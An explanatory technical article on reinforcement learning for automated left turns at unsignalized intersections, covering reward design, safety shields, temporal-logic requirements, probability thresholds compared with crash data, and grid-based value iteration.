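# Reinforcement learning with probabilistic safety guarantees for driving at urban intersections

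## A left turn across traffic as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) scoring the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have applied the method to automated driving for about a decade, mostly in simulators. Intersections without traffic lights are a common test case, because no signal determines who goes first and hand-written rules tend to be either too cautious or too simple for the variety of situations. But the method improves average reward, and a car can do very well on average while still crashing occasionally. Researchers working on probabilistic guarantees try to add a requirement such as "the car completes the turn without a collision with probability at least 0.9999".

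A car waits to turn left at an intersection without signals. Another car approaches from the opposite direction, and a pedestrian is about to cross the road that the turn leads into. The waiting car, whose decisions are under study, is called the ego vehicle. The scene is adapted from a simulation in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019), in which the other car came from the cross street.

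The usual mathematical model of such a scene is a Markov decision process (MDP). Its state consists of the position and speed of both cars and the pedestrian at one moment, and whether the oncoming car will go straight or turn. Its actions are what the ego vehicle can do at each time step. Bouton and colleagues allowed four, all along a fixed path: brake hard (−4 m/s²), brake moderately (−2 m/s²), hold speed, or accelerate (2 m/s²). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. In their simulation, the pedestrian walks at 1 m/s plus a random change of −1, 0 or 1 m/s, so the same action in the same state can turn out well or badly. The last part of the model is a reward function.

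"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua objected early on, in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), that real road users may not behave this way. A driver who has already waited for three cars may push in front of the fourth, and the model can't account for the effect of the wait unless the state includes it.

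A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that picks an action in each state. The return of a crossing is the sum of its rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If γ were 0.99, for example, a turn that takes 20 steps would return 0.82 and one that takes 60 steps would return 0.55, so the discount alone favours speed.

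Most of the methods in this field work with the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the values of neighbouring states are tied together by a rule named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma\,V^*(s')\bigr]$$

Here R is the immediate reward, T(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in state s′, and V*(s′) is the Q-value of the best action available there. To value "accelerate" while the oncoming car is 40 metres away, one finds the value of the best action in each possible next state and averages these values by probability. A learner that does not know T can use Q-learning, which starts with guesses and corrects Q(s, a) a little after each step, towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It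 has to try actions whose current estimates look poor, since the estimates may be wrong, so during training the ego vehicle will at some point pull out in front of the oncoming car.

### The price of a crash

The obvious remedy is to subtract reward for collisions. In the simplest version, described in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the designer picks a negative constant by hand and applies it whenever a collision occurs. The learner will then risk a collision if the reward it expects to gain exceeds the expected penalty.

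Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used +1 for getting through the intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out what these numbers imply for a left turn. They assumed that a successful turn takes 4 seconds, for a return of 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and standing still until the 20-second limit returns −1. Turning and standing still score the same at the success rate p that solves

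$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p)$$

which gives p ≈ 0.835. Under this reward, a policy that crashes in one turn out of six is as good as one that never moves. Over a turn of about 20 metres, that comes to one crash every 0.11 km.

The same reward also determines how much delay is equivalent to a crash. A crash subtracts 10 points and forfeits the 1 point for arriving, while each second of delay subtracts 0.05, so one crash is equivalent to 220 seconds of delay. A policy that saves 2.2 seconds on every turn but causes one extra crash per hundred turns would therefore get the same total reward, a trade-off nobody would write into a safety requirement.

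Newer designs have the same structure. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) uses +50 for a successful crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 per one-second step. Ignoring discounting, crashing instead of crossing successfully reduces the total reward by as much as 70 seconds of delay. Enough saved time can outweigh a crash in any weighted sum, so these values don't enforce the strict priority for safety that the paper claims.

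Published driving rewards can penalize crashes far too lightly. Of the nine that Knox and colleagues could evaluate, seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a drive than to never leaving the parking spot. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One came from a racing game, where safety hardly matters, and the calculations rest on assumed speeds and route lengths. But even the most cautious reward allowed about 2,000 times those teenagers' crash rate, a gap too large for better assumptions to close.

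Raising the penalty makes the learning problem harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a reward between −1 and 1 for ordinary manoeuvres and −r for an accident. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average return by pr. For that reduction to be noticeable, r must be far larger than 1/p. With a target of one accident in a billion manoeuvres, r must exceed a billion, and the variance of the return, roughly pr², then exceeds a billion too. The learner has to detect differences of size 1 against a standard deviation above 30,000, and it needs a billion manoeuvres on average to encounter one accident.

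Well before that point, the car may stop moving. Bouton and colleagues varied the collision penalty between −1 and −5, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and at −5 the car stayed where it started. This is unsurprising, because if waiting carries no penalty, a policy that crashes in a share c of its turns averages 1 − 6c, while standing still earns 0. Early in training, a policy that crashes in more than one turn in six does better by standing still, and if it stops attempting the turn, it can't learn to improve. Knox and colleagues add that whether a given penalty has this effect depends on how good the current policy is. They suggest starting from a competent policy, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

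*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes the same freezing and recommends more exploration, so that agents receive enough positive reward early on. Other fixes add terms to the reward. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, applies a small penalty whenever speed falls below 1 m/s. At a left turn, this also penalizes the ego vehicle for waiting, which is often the right thing to do. The size of each new term can also be set badly. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that, in driving tasks that included an unprotected left turn, a vehicle penalized more for collisions than for leaving the road drives off the road instead of learning to avoid the collision.

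*ROSARL* (2023) derives a penalty that provably leads to behaviour with the lowest possible probability of reaching unsafe states, and gives a method for estimating it during training, so the designer doesn't have to guess. But a designer who would accept one collision in 10,000 turns in exchange for reasonable progress can't specify that trade-off, because the penalty is set to minimise risk. The minimum might also be higher than one in 10,000.

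### Shields and the alternatives

Methods based on a constrained MDP also change the training objective. They maximise reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit, so the designer doesn't have to set the trade-off between reward and cost by hand. Another option is to leave training unchanged and check the finished policy by simulation or formal proof. Bouton and colleagues note that a policy that fails such a check must be redesigned or retrained, with no guarantee that the next one will pass.

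The remaining option is to restrict the actions. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, both in training and in use. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, add to the definition the important qualifier that the decisions are safe "within the assumed model".

Suppose the oncoming car is 25 metres away at 10 m/s and the pedestrian has just stepped onto the crosswalk. If the ego vehicle accelerates, it won't collide with anything in the next half second, but it will end up across the oncoming lane with the pedestrian blocking its way out, and by then no action helps. A shield therefore has to predict where an action will lead, which requires a model of how traffic can develop. The actions it allows in a given state form the safe action set. When that set is empty, the system uses a fallback, such as hard braking. A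 shield's permissiveness is how much of the safe behaviour it leaves available. A shield that allows only braking never causes a collision by pulling out, but it gives the agent no choices to learn from.

A shield can act before the learner chooses an action, by giving it a list of allowed actions, or afterwards, by replacing any unsafe choice with a safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives two options for what the learner should record for an action that was replaced, either a punishment or the reward that the substitute action earned. With either option, the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

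That paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, brought shielding into reinforcement learning from formal verification, the field that proves properties of hardware and software. Its shields enforce the requirement that a bad event never happens, which is often too strict at an intersection. If, under the model, the pedestrian has any chance of stepping out at the wrong moment, every way of entering the intersection could lead to a collision, so the shield blocks them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, relaxed the requirement to allow violations with small probability, and tested the result on Pac-Man and warehouse robots. Bouton's group independently developed a similar method and applied it to the left turn. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, also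 blocked actions at a left turn, using predicted trajectories of the other cars.

### Three claims about safety

Papers in this area call their policies safe on quite different grounds, and it's easy to take a weak claim for a strong one.

The most common ground for calling a policy safe is that it had no collisions in tests. Mokhtari and Wagner (2021), in *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, report this for a simulated car turning left through crowds of pedestrians, both at intersections like the training one and at others with a different layout. Bouton and colleagues also saw no collisions in 10,000 simulated runs per scenario, but they caution that more runs might well produce one, because their method's guarantee was a 0.9999 probability of safety. A policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on each turn has a 37% chance of completing 10,000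 independent runs without a crash.

An expected cost is an average, and what a low value means depends on which events the cost includes. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and all other events have a cost of 0, the expected cost is the collision probability. Designers often include other events. If a collision has a cost of 10 and a close pass has a cost of 1, an average of 0.01 per turn could mean one collision per thousand turns, or one close pass per hundred turns and no collisions.

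A proved bound guarantees that, in a stated model and from a stated starting situation, the policy reaches the goal without a collision with probability at least λ, where λ is the safety threshold and 1 − λ is the risk limit. Such bounds can look unimpressive beside test results. Isele and colleagues trained their policies without a collision, but their worked example, with one other car and a margin of three standard deviations around its predicted path, gives a bound of nearly 0.9% on the chance that the car leaves the region the planner allowed for. This bound also assumes that other drivers try to avoid danger.

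Using a shield does not by itself establish a bound either. Heck and colleagues point out that the standard probabilistic shields, which assess one action at a time, do not limit the risk of a whole run. When a proof does exist, whether it holds on the road depends on how good the model is. In the mathematics of Alshiekh and colleagues, a run counts as a success for the shield if the environment does something the model rules out, because the shield only has to work where the model holds. If the model lets pedestrians walk at up to 2 m/s, the proof does not cover a child who runs across at 4 m/s, whatever the value of λ.

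## Choosing the safety requirement and its probability

A proof of a safety bound needs a requirement that is either true or false of every possible run. "Drive safely" is too vague, because two people watching the same left turn may disagree about whether it was safe. Precise requirements are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL). Bouton and colleagues chose it partly because it can express rules that regulators first wrote in ordinary language.

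An LTL formula starts from labels, each of which is true or false in a given state. In the left turn of Bouton and colleagues, *collision* is true when the ego vehicle hits another road user, and *goal* is true when it has completed the turn and is 20 metres from the intersection. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". Four more operators deal with time:

| Formula | Name | When a run satisfies it |
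|---|---|---|
| X a | next | a is true at the next step |
| F a | eventually | a is true now or at some later step |
| G a | globally | a is true now and at every later step |
| a U b | until | b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that |

*Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives examples of instructions a driving instructor might use. "Always stay in lane" requires the temporal operator G, and "eventually turn left" requires F.

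The formula also needs a minimum probability. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the requirement as P≥λ(φ). A policy meets it if a run from the initial state satisfies the formula φ with probability at least λ.

### Never collide, or arrive without colliding

Bouton and colleagues explain their notation with the formula G ¬collision, "never collide", and a probability threshold of 0.99. For their experiment, they use ¬collision U goal, "no collision until the goal is reached", with a threshold of 0.9999. A car that stays at the stop line forever satisfies G ¬collision as long as nobody drives into it, but it fails ¬collision U goal because it never reaches the goal.

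The "until" formula looks like the better choice, but it treats a failure to arrive exactly like a crash. If a delivery van permanently blocks the exit in one turn out of a thousand, no policy can satisfy the formula with probability above 0.999, so even a car that never touches anything cannot meet a threshold of 0.9999. The formula also sets no deadline, so a car that waits 20 minutes and then turns safely satisfies it.

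The two formulas also differ in how violations can be detected. G ¬collision is a safety formula, meaning that every violation can be detected after a finite time, in this case when the car crashes. The formula ¬collision U goal is not, because a car that waits forever violates it, but no finite recording can show this, since the car might still go. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accepts only safety formulas, so it can't enforce the "until" version as it stands. Adding a deadline, such as "reach the goal within 100 steps without a collision", makes it a safety formula, because any violation can then be detected within 100 steps.

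The alternative is to keep G ¬collision as the requirement and use the reward to encourage progress. The car may then stand still, but it earns no reward for doing so. The advantage is that 1 − λ refers only to collisions, and the designer can track separately how often the car gets stuck.

### What counts as a violation

Defining *collision* requires several decisions. If any contact counts, then so does another driver rear-ending the ego vehicle while it waits. If that happened once in 5,000 turns regardless of the policy, no policy could meet a safety threshold of 0.9999.

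A designer might therefore want to count only collisions that the ego vehicle causes, but the shield needs a definition of fault that it can evaluate from the state. The rule "count a contact only if the ego vehicle is moving" is easy to evaluate but dangerous, because it would not count a collision in which the ego vehicle pulls into the oncoming lane and stops just before impact. A learner rewarded for speed may well exploit this loophole. Counting every contact removes the loophole, although it also includes collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause.

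Crash rates depend heavily on how severe a crash must be to count. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) discusses a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, which estimated one crash per 15,414 miles. Counting only crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, defined as impacts at 5 mph or more, the estimate was one per 85,027 miles, a rate about five and a half times lower. (The paper also argues that the study's method overstates the human crash rate.) A probability threshold therefore means little unless the requirement specifies which crashes it covers. One option is to set two requirements, such as a 0.9999 probability of avoiding any contact and a 0.999999 probability of avoiding contact above 5 mph.

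The formula can also include traffic rules. "Stay off the crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it" becomes G ¬(pedestrian_on_crosswalk ∧ ego_on_crosswalk). *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (2022) splits each written rule into a spatial part and a temporal part, and proposes running the formal versions side by side to find rules that conflict. For example, a car halfway through a left turn, with a pedestrian stepping out ahead, may have to choose between blocking the oncoming lane and entering the crosswalk. If one formula joins both rules with ∧, it treats the two violations as equally bad, so it gives the shield no basis for choosing the milder one. Separate thresholds for the two rules at least record which violation the designer is more willing to accept.

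### Which measure of risk

Each run either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't, so LTL leads naturally to a limit on the probability of violating the formula. The other two common measures use a cost C, which adds up everything bad that happens in one turn. Expected cost is the average of C over all turns. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of C over only the worst turns, and the designer chooses what share of turns to include.

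The three can rank policies differently by safety. For example, suppose policies A and B each drive 10,000 turns. Policy A has one serious crash with a cost of 100, and policy B has ten minor bumps with a cost of 10 each.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision per turn | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Expected cost per turn | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% of turns | 100 | 10 |

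Policy A does better under a limit on probability, the two policies are equal under a limit on expected cost, and B does better under this CVaR. The advantage of CVaR depends on choosing a small enough share. Over the worst 1% of turns (100 turns), both policies average a cost of 1, because that share includes all of either policy's crashes and the rest of its turns are harmless. For collisions as rare as these, CVaR over the worst 1% or 5% is the expected cost multiplied by a constant. Some training methods also discount costs later in the run, which further changes the quantity being limited.

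### Per step, per turn or per mile

The safety requirement also needs to specify the period its probability covers. A collision risk of 0.0001 at every time step adds up to about 0.006 over a turn of 60 steps, or one crash in 167 turns. If 0.0001 is instead the risk for a whole turn, the risk for a trip with four such turns is about 0.0004.

At the other extreme, a requirement that the car never collide can cover too long a period. If the car has a collision risk of 0.0001 on each turn, its chance of having avoided a collision falls below one half after 6,931 turns and approaches zero as it keeps driving. G ¬collision with a threshold of 0.9999 therefore makes sense only if the run ends, usually when the car reaches its goal.

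Rates per mile are the most common in crash statistics, but they obscure the risk of individual turns. If a five-mile trip includes four left turns, each with a collision probability of 0.0001, the turns alone produce an average of one collision per 12,500 miles. That rate is already higher than the San Francisco estimate for ride-hail drivers, which covers every kind of crash. But a per-mile limit averages over the easy stretches, so a car could meet it with poor left turns and excellent driving everywhere else. For a policy that handles only intersections, a limit per turn is more informative.

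### From one turn to a fleet

A threshold of 0.9999 per turn permits one collision in 10,000 turns. If a robotaxi fleet gives 500,000 rides a week and each ride is assumed to include four such turns, the fleet makes 2 million turns a week. The threshold then permits 200 collisions a week, or more than 10,000 a year.

Fleets of this size already exist. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the robotaxi company Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September 2026. Nearly half of the miles its cars drive there carry no passenger. If the empty miles have as many left turns as the others, counting turns per ride misses almost half of them, and the 200 collisions become nearly 400. These collision counts do not describe how Waymo's cars actually perform. In a comparison with human drivers over 56.7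 million miles, cited by *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the cars' largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The 0.9999 requirement can be compared with human driving using the average crash rates in *2024 Crash Data on California State Highways* (2026), published by Caltrans, the state's transport department. At urban four-way intersections, the rate is 0.20 crashes per million entering vehicles where only some approaches have a stop or yield sign, and 0.33 where there are traffic lights. At urban T-junctions where only some approaches have such signs, it is 0.13. The rates cover police-reported crashes on state highways, including those with only property damage, and are based mainly on data from 2015 to 2019. At the four-way intersections with signs, 48.6% of the crashes injured or killed someone.

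The threshold permits 100 collisions per million turns, which is 500 times the human rate of 0.20. This comparison is unfair to the automated car. A typical crash involves two of the entering vehicles, so the rate per driver is closer to 0.4. Most vehicles at these intersections probably go straight along the main road, which is easier than turning left. Drivers also don't report every scrape to the police. But even under the generous assumptions that a left turn is ten times as dangerous as the average passage and that police hear of only one crash in three, the human rate would be 12 per million turns. A car that only just meets 0.9999 would still crash about eight times as often.

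On these assumptions, a threshold at the human level would be about 0.999988. It would still permit 24 collisions a week in the imagined fleet, which might not satisfy the public. Limiting the fleet to one collision a week would require a threshold of 0.9999995.

Bouton and colleagues don't derive their safety threshold of 0.9999 from crash statistics, and their simulator is much harsher than a real street. When no other car is present, a new one appears with probability 0.7 at the next step. With one car and one pedestrian to avoid, a hand-written policy similar to the one the other cars follow crashed in 3.62% of runs, about 180,000 times the Caltrans rate of 0.20 per million. Reaching 0.9999 in this simulator is an achievement, but it can't be carried over to real roads as a crash rate, so the threshold has to be chosen together with the mix of situations it covers.

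The designer may also need to require a higher probability of safety than the one they want to achieve. Bouton and colleagues compute their probabilities on a grid of positions and speeds, which introduces some error, and they suggest a more conservative threshold to compensate. If the error could be as large as 0.00005, a designer who wants a 0.9999 probability of safety would have to require 0.99995.

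### How many clean turns prove the point

Anyone who wants to check a threshold by testing needs a surprising number of trials. If a policy crashes with probability p on each turn, and the turns are independent, it completes n turns without a crash with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean series solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the risk. If the true risk were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would have been less than 5%.

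A tester needs about 30,000 turns without a collision to show that the risk is below 0.0001. Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 without a collision, which only shows that the risk is below 0.0003. For each scenario, the tests alone therefore establish a safety probability of at least 0.9997, and the claim of 0.9999 rests on the calculation in the model. If one collision occurs in n turns, the upper bound on the risk rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 turns in total.

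A policy must also be much safer than the requirement to have a good chance of passing such a test. One with a true risk of 0.0001 per turn completes 30,000 turns without a failure only 5% of the time, while one with a tenth of that risk does so 74% of the time. Retraining produces a new policy, so the count restarts from zero. The turns must also be sampled independently from the traffic the requirement covers, so replaying 50 scenes 600 times each does not count as 30,000 trials.

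Older estimates for whole vehicles use the same arithmetic. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) puts human driving at one crash per 160,000 miles and one fatal crash per 65 million miles. It cites a calculation that a car must drive 725,000 miles without a crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it crashes less often than a human driver, or 300 million miles for fatal crashes. These distances are almost exactly 4.6 times the human figures, because the 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence.

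For the left turn, showing a risk below 0.4 per million takes 7.5 million clean turns. The imagined fleet would complete that many in less than four weeks, but it would already be carrying passengers. Developers can get an earlier signal from minor collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) sorts events into severity classes from S0 to S3, and the mildest are by far the most frequent, so their rate takes fewer miles to measure. Estimating the rate of serious crashes from minor collisions requires assuming a ratio between the two, and a ratio taken from human drivers may not hold for a car that makes different mistakes.

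## Computing the safe actions and training within them

Bouton and colleagues first compute, for every state and each of the four accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s², the ego vehicle's highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision, and store the results in a table. They then train the vehicle by reinforcement learning, allowing only actions whose probability exceeds the safety threshold λ. Because this restriction limits the risk of collision, the reward only has to encourage speed.

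### A finite model of the intersection

A table needs a finite number of rows, but positions and speeds vary continuously, so Bouton and colleagues discretize both. They place a grid point every 2 metres along each lane and use speed steps of 2 m/s for vehicles and 1 m/s for pedestrians. This gives 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. The other car's state also records which of four routes it is taking, and the pedestrian may be on any of three crosswalks. The other car and the pedestrian can each also be absent, a state that represents a car or pedestrian who may appear at the next step.

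A joint model of the ego vehicle, the car and the pedestrian needs a state for every combination of their individual states, which is about 23 million states (204 × 793 × 145). With four actions, the table would have almost 94 million entries. Bouton and colleagues instead solved two smaller models, one of the ego vehicle and the car (161,772 states) and one of the ego vehicle and the pedestrian (29,580 states). When the car and the pedestrian were both present, an action had to be allowed under both models. In their follow-up paper on scene decomposition, they did solve the joint model, using parallel computation.

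The transition probabilities come from assumptions about how people behave. The other car yields to a pedestrian who is crossing. When turning left, it gives way to other vehicles and uses the time to collision to decide when to go. Otherwise it follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers keep their speed and distance. The simulation then randomly adds −1, 0 or 1 m/s² to the resulting acceleration.

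These assumptions determine which gaps the table marks as safe. If the modelled drivers brake more readily than real ones, the computed probabilities are too high. Bouton and colleagues warn that the results hold in the real world only if the model is conservative, yet their simulated driver always yields to crossing pedestrians, which many real drivers don't do.

### The highest probability of success

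The requirement is ¬collision U goal. A collision ends the run, so a run satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches the goal, and the task becomes finding the highest probability of reaching a goal state. For more complicated LTL formulas, the software must also add to each state a record of how much of the formula the run has fulfilled. POMDPModelChecking.jl, a package from the same Stanford laboratory, automates the conversion. In an example on its *Model Checking Solver* page, the user types the formula as "!crash U goal".

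The algorithm, called value iteration, starts by giving goal states the value 1 and all other states the value 0. It then updates every state and action again and again:

$$P_{k+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} P_k(s',a')$$

This is the Bellman rule without rewards or discounting, so a turn that succeeds after 60 steps counts as much as one that succeeds after 20. After k updates, the table contains the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps. The values rise with each update, and the algorithm stops when they barely change.

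The final value P(s, a) is the highest probability of success if the ego vehicle takes action a now and the safest available action at every later step. The safe action set contains every action that passes the threshold:

$$\mathrm{Act}(s) = \{\,a \mid P(s,a) > \lambda\,\}$$

Limiting the risk of each action does not automatically limit the risk of the whole crossing, because the learner does not have to take the safest action later.

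Jansen and colleagues instead calculate risk only over a fixed number of steps, called a horizon. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by researchers who helped develop the method, notes that systems that run forever often need a horizon because their risk keeps accumulating. Bouton and colleagues do not need one because a left turn has a natural end. A horizon that is too short can miss a collision, for example if it covers two seconds and the oncoming car is three seconds away.

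### Two gaps worked by hand

A small example shows what the algorithm does. The ego vehicle waits at the line. At each step, it faces a wide or narrow gap in the traffic and can go or wait. Going succeeds with probability 0.99995 in a wide gap and 0.99 in a narrow one, and otherwise causes a collision. Waiting is harmless, and the next gap is wide with probability 0.3 and narrow with 0.7.

The first update gives "go" its two success probabilities and leaves "wait" at 0, since waiting cannot reach the goal in one step. The second update averages the best values for the two gaps, so the value of waiting becomes 0.3 × 0.99995 + 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.992985. Waiting is now better than going in a narrow gap. From then on, each update uses the previous value of waiting in place of the 0.99:

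| Update | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.992985 |
| 3 | 0.995075 |
| 10 | 0.999548 |
| 15 | 0.999883 |
| 16 | 0.999903 |
| Limit | 0.99995 |

The limit x solves x = 0.3 × 0.99995 + 0.7x, which gives x = 0.99995. A patient car gets a wide gap sooner or later, so its only risk is that of the crossing itself. With λ = 0.9999, the safe action sets are:

| Gap | Go | Wait | Safe action set |
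|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | go, wait |
| Narrow | 0.99 | 0.99995 | wait |

If the algorithm stopped before the 16th update, waiting would still appear too risky and the set of safe actions for the narrow gap would be empty. Stopping early can only make the values too low, so it makes the algorithm unnecessarily cautious but never causes it to approve a dangerous action.

In the wide gap, the shield permits both actions, so the learner chooses the one with the higher expected return. If reaching the goal earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, going is worth 0.99995 and waiting about 0.967, so the learner goes. It needs the shield in the narrow gap, where going is worth 0.99 under the same reward. An unrestricted learner would go there too and crash once in a hundred attempts. Without a shield, the designer would need a collision penalty above about 2.3 to make waiting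 the better choice.

Very small risks can change the safe action sets. Suppose each step of waiting now carries a 0.00002 chance that another driver hits the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle waits a little over three steps on average for a wide gap, and the value of waiting falls to about 0.99988. The safe action set is then empty for the narrow gap and contains only "go" for the wide gap. In the narrow gap, the ego vehicle has to fall back on the safest action, which is still to wait. It behaves as before, but every available action now exceeds the risk limit.

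### Positions between the grid points

The simulated road users move continuously, so they are almost never exactly on a grid point. Bouton and colleagues estimate the probability for a state between grid points by interpolation, averaging the values at the surrounding grid points and giving nearer points more weight.

The interpolated value can be wrong. Suppose the table gives "accelerate" a value of 0.99988 when the oncoming car is 24 metres away and 0.99998 when it is 26 metres away. At 25 metres, interpolation gives 0.99993, and the shield allows the action. But if most of the drop in risk occurs between 25 and 26 metres, the true value at 25 metres may be 0.99989, and the shield should have blocked the action. A stricter threshold of 0.99995 would have prevented this mistake, but Bouton and colleagues don't calculate how large a margin their grid needs. The guarantee of 0.9999 therefore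 holds for the grid model, but only approximately for the simulator in which they tested it.

The grid also distorts movement. A pedestrian walking at 1 m/s covers half a metre in a half-second time step. If a model rounded every position to the nearest 2 metres, the pedestrian would return to the same grid point at each step and never reach the road. One remedy is to let the pedestrian stay put with probability 0.75 and advance 2 metres with probability 0.25. This makes the average speed correct but the arrival time random.

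Other researchers calculate bounds that include the error. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) describes using the least favourable point of each cell in every update, which gives a lower bound on safety for all points in the cell. Using the most favourable point gives an upper bound. If the two bounds for an action are 0.9997 and 0.99999, the grid is too coarse to decide whether the action meets 0.9999. A finer grid helps but requires much more computation. Each of the three road users has a position and a speed, so halving every grid step multiplies the 23 million joint states by about 64, to 1.5 billion.

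The lower bound can also be too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes the car is at the worst point of its cell at every step, which a real car can't be. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) develops finite models that give tighter bounds with less computation. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) treats every state in a cell as if it were at the centre, encloses the resulting error in a ball of fixed radius, and makes the controller robust to any error within that ball. For a car, this would be like keeping a fixed extra distance from everything.

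A shield that must rule out every violation can handle the grid more simply. It assumes that the car can move from one cell to another if any point in the first can lead to any point in the second. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) includes a theorem that a shield computed this way for the cells also protects the continuous system. The drawback is that the shield must treat a whole cell as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe. For example, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 8 metres to stop from 8 m/s and 12.5 metres from 10 m/s. In the cell for speeds of 8 to 10 m/s and distances of 10 to 12 metres from the crosswalk, a car travelling at 8 m/s from 12 metres away can stop in time, but a car travelling at 10 m/s from 10 metres away can't. The shield must therefore treat both as unable to stop.

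*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports that a badly fitting grid makes shields overly conservative, and that in extreme cases no grid in the original coordinates works. The paper therefore changes the coordinates before applying a grid. For the braking car, a suitable coordinate would be the distance left over after stopping, because a single value separates the states in which the car can stop in time from those in which it can't.

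Finding every possible move between cells can be intractable when the dynamics are complicated. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) instead simulates a systematic selection of starting points in each cell and records where they lead. This is practical for many systems, but the selection may miss a dangerous move, so the safety claim is statistical.

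Such errors occurred when Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, tested shields at an intersection and at a crosswalk in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The shields were designed for the worst possible behaviour from other road users, and the one for the intersection used a grid with steps of 2 metres and 1 m/s. Occasionally the car entered a state for which the shield had no safe action, which could not happen if the grid model were exact. The car did not violate the safety requirement as a result, and Cano Córdoba expects a finer grid to make the problem negligible.

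### Training with the allowed actions

Bouton and colleagues use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-function. For the scenario with one other car, the network receives 12 numbers: the position, heading and speed of both vehicles, and a code for the other car's route. It has three layers of 32 nodes, which amounts to fewer than 3,000 adjustable weights. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, training changes the weights to reduce the squared error

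$$\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)^2$$

The program stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly, giving priority to those where the network's estimate was furthest off.

Ordinary Q-learning explores by taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. Bouton and colleagues restrict both choices to the safe action set. If the set is empty, the ego vehicle takes the action with the highest success probability in the table. When both a car and a pedestrian are present, there are two tables, and the safest action may differ between them, so the ego vehicle brakes hard instead. They state that hard braking is always safe in their scenario. That can't be assumed elsewhere, because a car that stops halfway through a turn may be in someone's path.

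The maximum in the error formula needs the same restriction. The learner never tries a blocked action, so experience never corrects the network's estimate of its value. In the narrow gap of the example, the network might happen to give "go" a value of 1.2. If the maximum includes that value, training will overestimate the value of waiting. Some versions of deep Q-learning and other algorithms accept a list of forbidden actions as an additional input, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes, which makes this type of shield easy to add.

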